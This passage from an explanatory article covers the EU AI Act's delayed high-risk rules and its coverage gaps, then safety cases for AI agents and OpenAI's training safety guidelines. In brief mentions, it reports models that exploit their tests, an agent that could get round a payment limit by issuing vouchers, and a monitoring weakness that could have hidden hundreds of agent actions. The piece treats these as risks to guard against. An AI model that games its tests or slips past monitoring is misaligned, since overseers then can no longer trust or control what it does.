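The dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, defended the planned delay as a way to have standards and guidelines in place first. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, replies that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline does not fix.

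The duties will also leave gaps. The listed uses cover an agent that screens an airline's job applicants but not one that handles its refunds. According to the Legal 500, systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Regulators may have to decide whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant change.

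Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The amending law also makes bias easier to investigate. Companies that provide or use any AI system may now process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An employer might previously have been unable to compare groups because it was not allowed to record who belonged to them.

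### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. The airline might begin with the claim that its agent will not pay any customer more than $200 in 30 days without staff approval, and break this into smaller claims:

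| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the payment software | A review of the agent's credentials, and attempts to get round the software |
| The software adds up each customer's payments correctly | Tests that include requests arriving at the same moment |
| Staff will notice if either of these stops being true | Alarm drills, and a fresh review after every change |

A reviewer can then challenge each part, for example by asking whether the agent could issue vouchers instead. The method makes weak evidence harder to hide, though it doesn't strengthen it. The airline could not defend the claim that the agent "will never tell a customer anything false" and would have to replace it with one it could support, such as an error rate below 1% on questions like those in its tests.

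OpenAI proposed applying the idea to the training of its most advanced models on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines with three parts:

- Alignment training would remove tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit their tests.
- Containment would rely on stronger sandboxes, which the developer would repeatedly attack using its own models.
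- Monitoring would keep tamper-proof records, alert a person to dangerous behaviour and pause the run automatically.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to agents in use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. thezvi thought the full proposal might not be enough but would be far better than current practice.

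By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and other controls after release. A safety case for training would therefore need to show that monitoring captures what the agents do. The weakness that METR and Redwood found, which could have hidden hundreds of actions, is the kind of evidence that would defeat that claim.

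It also matters who judges the safety case. OpenAI's own advisory group may review its decisions, under the oversight of a committee of its foundation's board. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to satisfy a certifying authority before its systems enter service. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Common standards would let outsiders compare the companies' safety cases, but a body that the companies create would need to be independent enough to reject one.
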